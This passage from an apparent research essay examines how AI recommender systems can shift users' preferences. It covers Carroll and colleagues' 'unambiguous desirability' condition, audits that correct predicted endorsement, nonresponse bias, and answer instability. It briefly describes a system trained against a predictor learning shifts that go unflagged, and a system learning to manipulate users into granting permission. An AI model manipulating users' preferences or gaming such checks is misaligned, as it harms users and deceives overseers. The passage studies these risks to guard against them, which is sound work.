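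A veto still weakens if the designer trains a system against it, because training favours shifts that the predictor fails to flag. A veto also protects the user's current situation, whatever it is. If the influenced Bob would object to losing his conspiracy theories, a predictor that reports this correctly would stop the system from leaving him alone. The rule needs a fixed definition of inaction and some protection against relying on one state of the user.

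### When every preference state has to agree

Carroll and colleagues supply both in a condition they call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π meets it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable preference state θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total value of what happens under π, as the user would score it in state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. In every state the user could come to be in, they must like having the system at least as much as not having it. Among the policies that meet this condition, Carroll and colleagues would choose one that cannot be improved for any state without making it worse for another.

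Only inaction passes for Bob, because his natural self prefers it to any exposure to conspiracy theories. Diana's scores match his, so the trainer is never allowed to nudge her to exercise. An action can still pass if both selves prefer it to inaction. If the system could recommend recipes, for example, the natural Bob would score them at +15 and inaction at +10, and the influenced Bob would score them at −80 and inaction at −100. Where only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

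The condition protects users only if the designer has listed the right states and knows how the person would judge from each. The user has been in few of those states, so the designer must predict most of the judgments. Suppose a user has five reachable states and would welcome a shift in all of them, but the predictor wrongly reports an objection 10 percent of the time for each, independently. The shift passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the rule wrongly blocks about 41 percent of such shifts. Leaving out a state can instead let through a shift that the user would object to from that state. If the designer omitted the natural Bob, for example, the rule would classify conspiracy theories as unambiguously desirable.

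### Permission to predict

Users can say in advance whether a prediction may stand in for their answer. Asking for this permission does not require a drift forecast, as asking for consent to a particular shift does, because the request describes a procedure rather than a change in the user.

Some evidence suggests that people like the general idea. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* reports a survey of 1,000 people in the United States, designed and run before ChatGPT's release. The survey asked how a future AI assistant, government adviser or robot worker should decide what to do, and which designs people would trust. One option was for the AI to do what it believes its users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it". Options involving reflection were generally rated higher than the others. The best-rated option across the scenarios was for the AI to do whatever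 it believes is best for society, and letting the company decide was rated very low. Following the users' own values was popular except for the government adviser.

But the survey described an AI that was smarter than the smartest people and understood human emotions very well. Respondents who liked the idea of it acting on what it imagined they would endorse on reflection were picturing a good predictor. They might feel differently about one that misses 80 out of every 100 objectors. Also, even if the average response is favourable, only the people who said yes have given their permission.

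A designer could ask each user for permission to use predictions in place of their answers, tell them how often the predictor was wrong in the latest audit, and keep collecting real answers from those who decline. The designer should keep this request separate from anything the system is trained to influence, or the system may learn to obtain permission as well as approval.

### What an average correction leaves wrong

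In the first worked example, the audit shows that endorsement is about 65 percent, not 80. The predictor still counts 8,000 of the 10,000 users as endorsers, and if the audit is representative, about 2,000 of those 8,000 object. The designer now knows roughly how many of them object but can't tell which ones. Krsteski and colleagues stress that the statistical guarantee covers the corrected estimate, not the simulated answers behind it. A company can use the audit to decide whether to keep a feed, but a system that acts on each user's predicted verdict will make the same mistakes as before.

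A random audit also measures small groups imprecisely. If a group makes up 5 percent of users, an audit of 200 users includes about ten of its members, and the standard error for that group is around 15 percentage points. To learn whether the feed harms them, the designer has to deliberately survey more of them.

An audit also goes out of date when the feed changes. In the example, optimizing the feed raised the share of heavy viewers, whose approval the predictor overestimates, from 1 percent of users to 30 percent. An audit of 200 users before optimization would include about two heavy viewers and suggest a correction of around half a point. That correction would lower the optimized feed's predicted approval from 76 percent to 75.5, but true approval is 61. A new audit of 200 users under the optimized feed would include about 60 heavy viewers and detect most of the 15-point overestimate.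 Wang and colleagues note more generally that carrying a correction from one population to another requires further assumptions about how far the two overlap and whether the errors stay the same.

When designers pick the feed with the best audit result, that result overstates the feed's quality, just as predicted endorsement does when they pick by that instead. With ten equally good feeds and 200 answers each, the overstatement is about five points, so designers need a fresh sample to judge the chosen feed.

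Nonresponse can also bias the correction. On Kuaishou, users answer fewer than 2 percent of the questionnaires they are shown, so choosing at random whom to ask doesn't produce a random set of answers. If users who endorse the shift in the first example were twice as likely to respond as those who object, the corrected estimate would be about 74 percent instead of 65, and the answers would not reveal the error. Paying a small random group to respond would probably improve the estimate more than showing the questionnaire to thousands more people.

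### Answers that change

The correction treats each real answer as the truth about that user, but people do not always give the same answer twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They changed their answers more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

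Suppose 10 percent of the answers in an audit are momentary slips. A perfect predictor of users' settled views, which correctly reports that 80 percent endorse the shift, would appear to be wrong about 16 of 160 endorsers and 4 of 40 objectors. The strong predictor has the same results in the table. Correcting its estimate from 80 to 74 percent would then introduce an error.

Asking some users twice helps to distinguish random slips from real changes of opinion. If the slips are random, about 18 percent of users will answer differently the second time, with roughly equal numbers moving in each direction. A real change of opinion across the group would tend to move more people one way. The two are harder to distinguish in a single person. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to consider fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary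 at random. Relying on fewer features might reflect clearer judgment or just boredom, and the choices alone do not show which.

Repeating the question does not help with a user whom the system has influenced, since that user may give the same answer every time. Correcting predictions with such answers, like retraining on them, gradually replaces the verdict users would have given before they saw the feed with the influenced one. A designer can preserve the earlier verdict by questioning new users before they see the feed and reporting their answers separately, but still has to decide which answers should count.

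### Asking again after reflection

An audit of ordinary answers measures what people think now. If the designer wants to know what people would think after reflection, they still have to model how the answers would change, unless some people get the relevant information and time to think, then answer again.

The same arithmetic also works for a second step. Suppose 50 of the 200 audited users get a plain account of how the feed works, a record of how their own viewing has changed, and a week to think about it. Nine who had endorsed the shift now object, and three who had objected now endorse it. The average change is −6 / 50, or −12 points, so the estimate falls from 65 to 53 percent. Its standard error is about 7 points, roughly the same as using only the 50 answers given after reflection.

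Some of the 12 people would have changed their answers anyway. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least nine of the 12 would go in that direction about 7 percent of the time. To separate the effect of reflection from ordinary instability, the designer should also question a comparison group twice, a week apart, without giving them anything to read in between.

The result depends on what the explanation says. A platform that explains its own feed can make it sound better than it is, and a hostile critic's explanation could turn people against a change they had good reason to like. Researchers could give different users different explanations and see whether the verdicts agree. If they don't, the audit has measured the effect of the wording as well as that of reflection.
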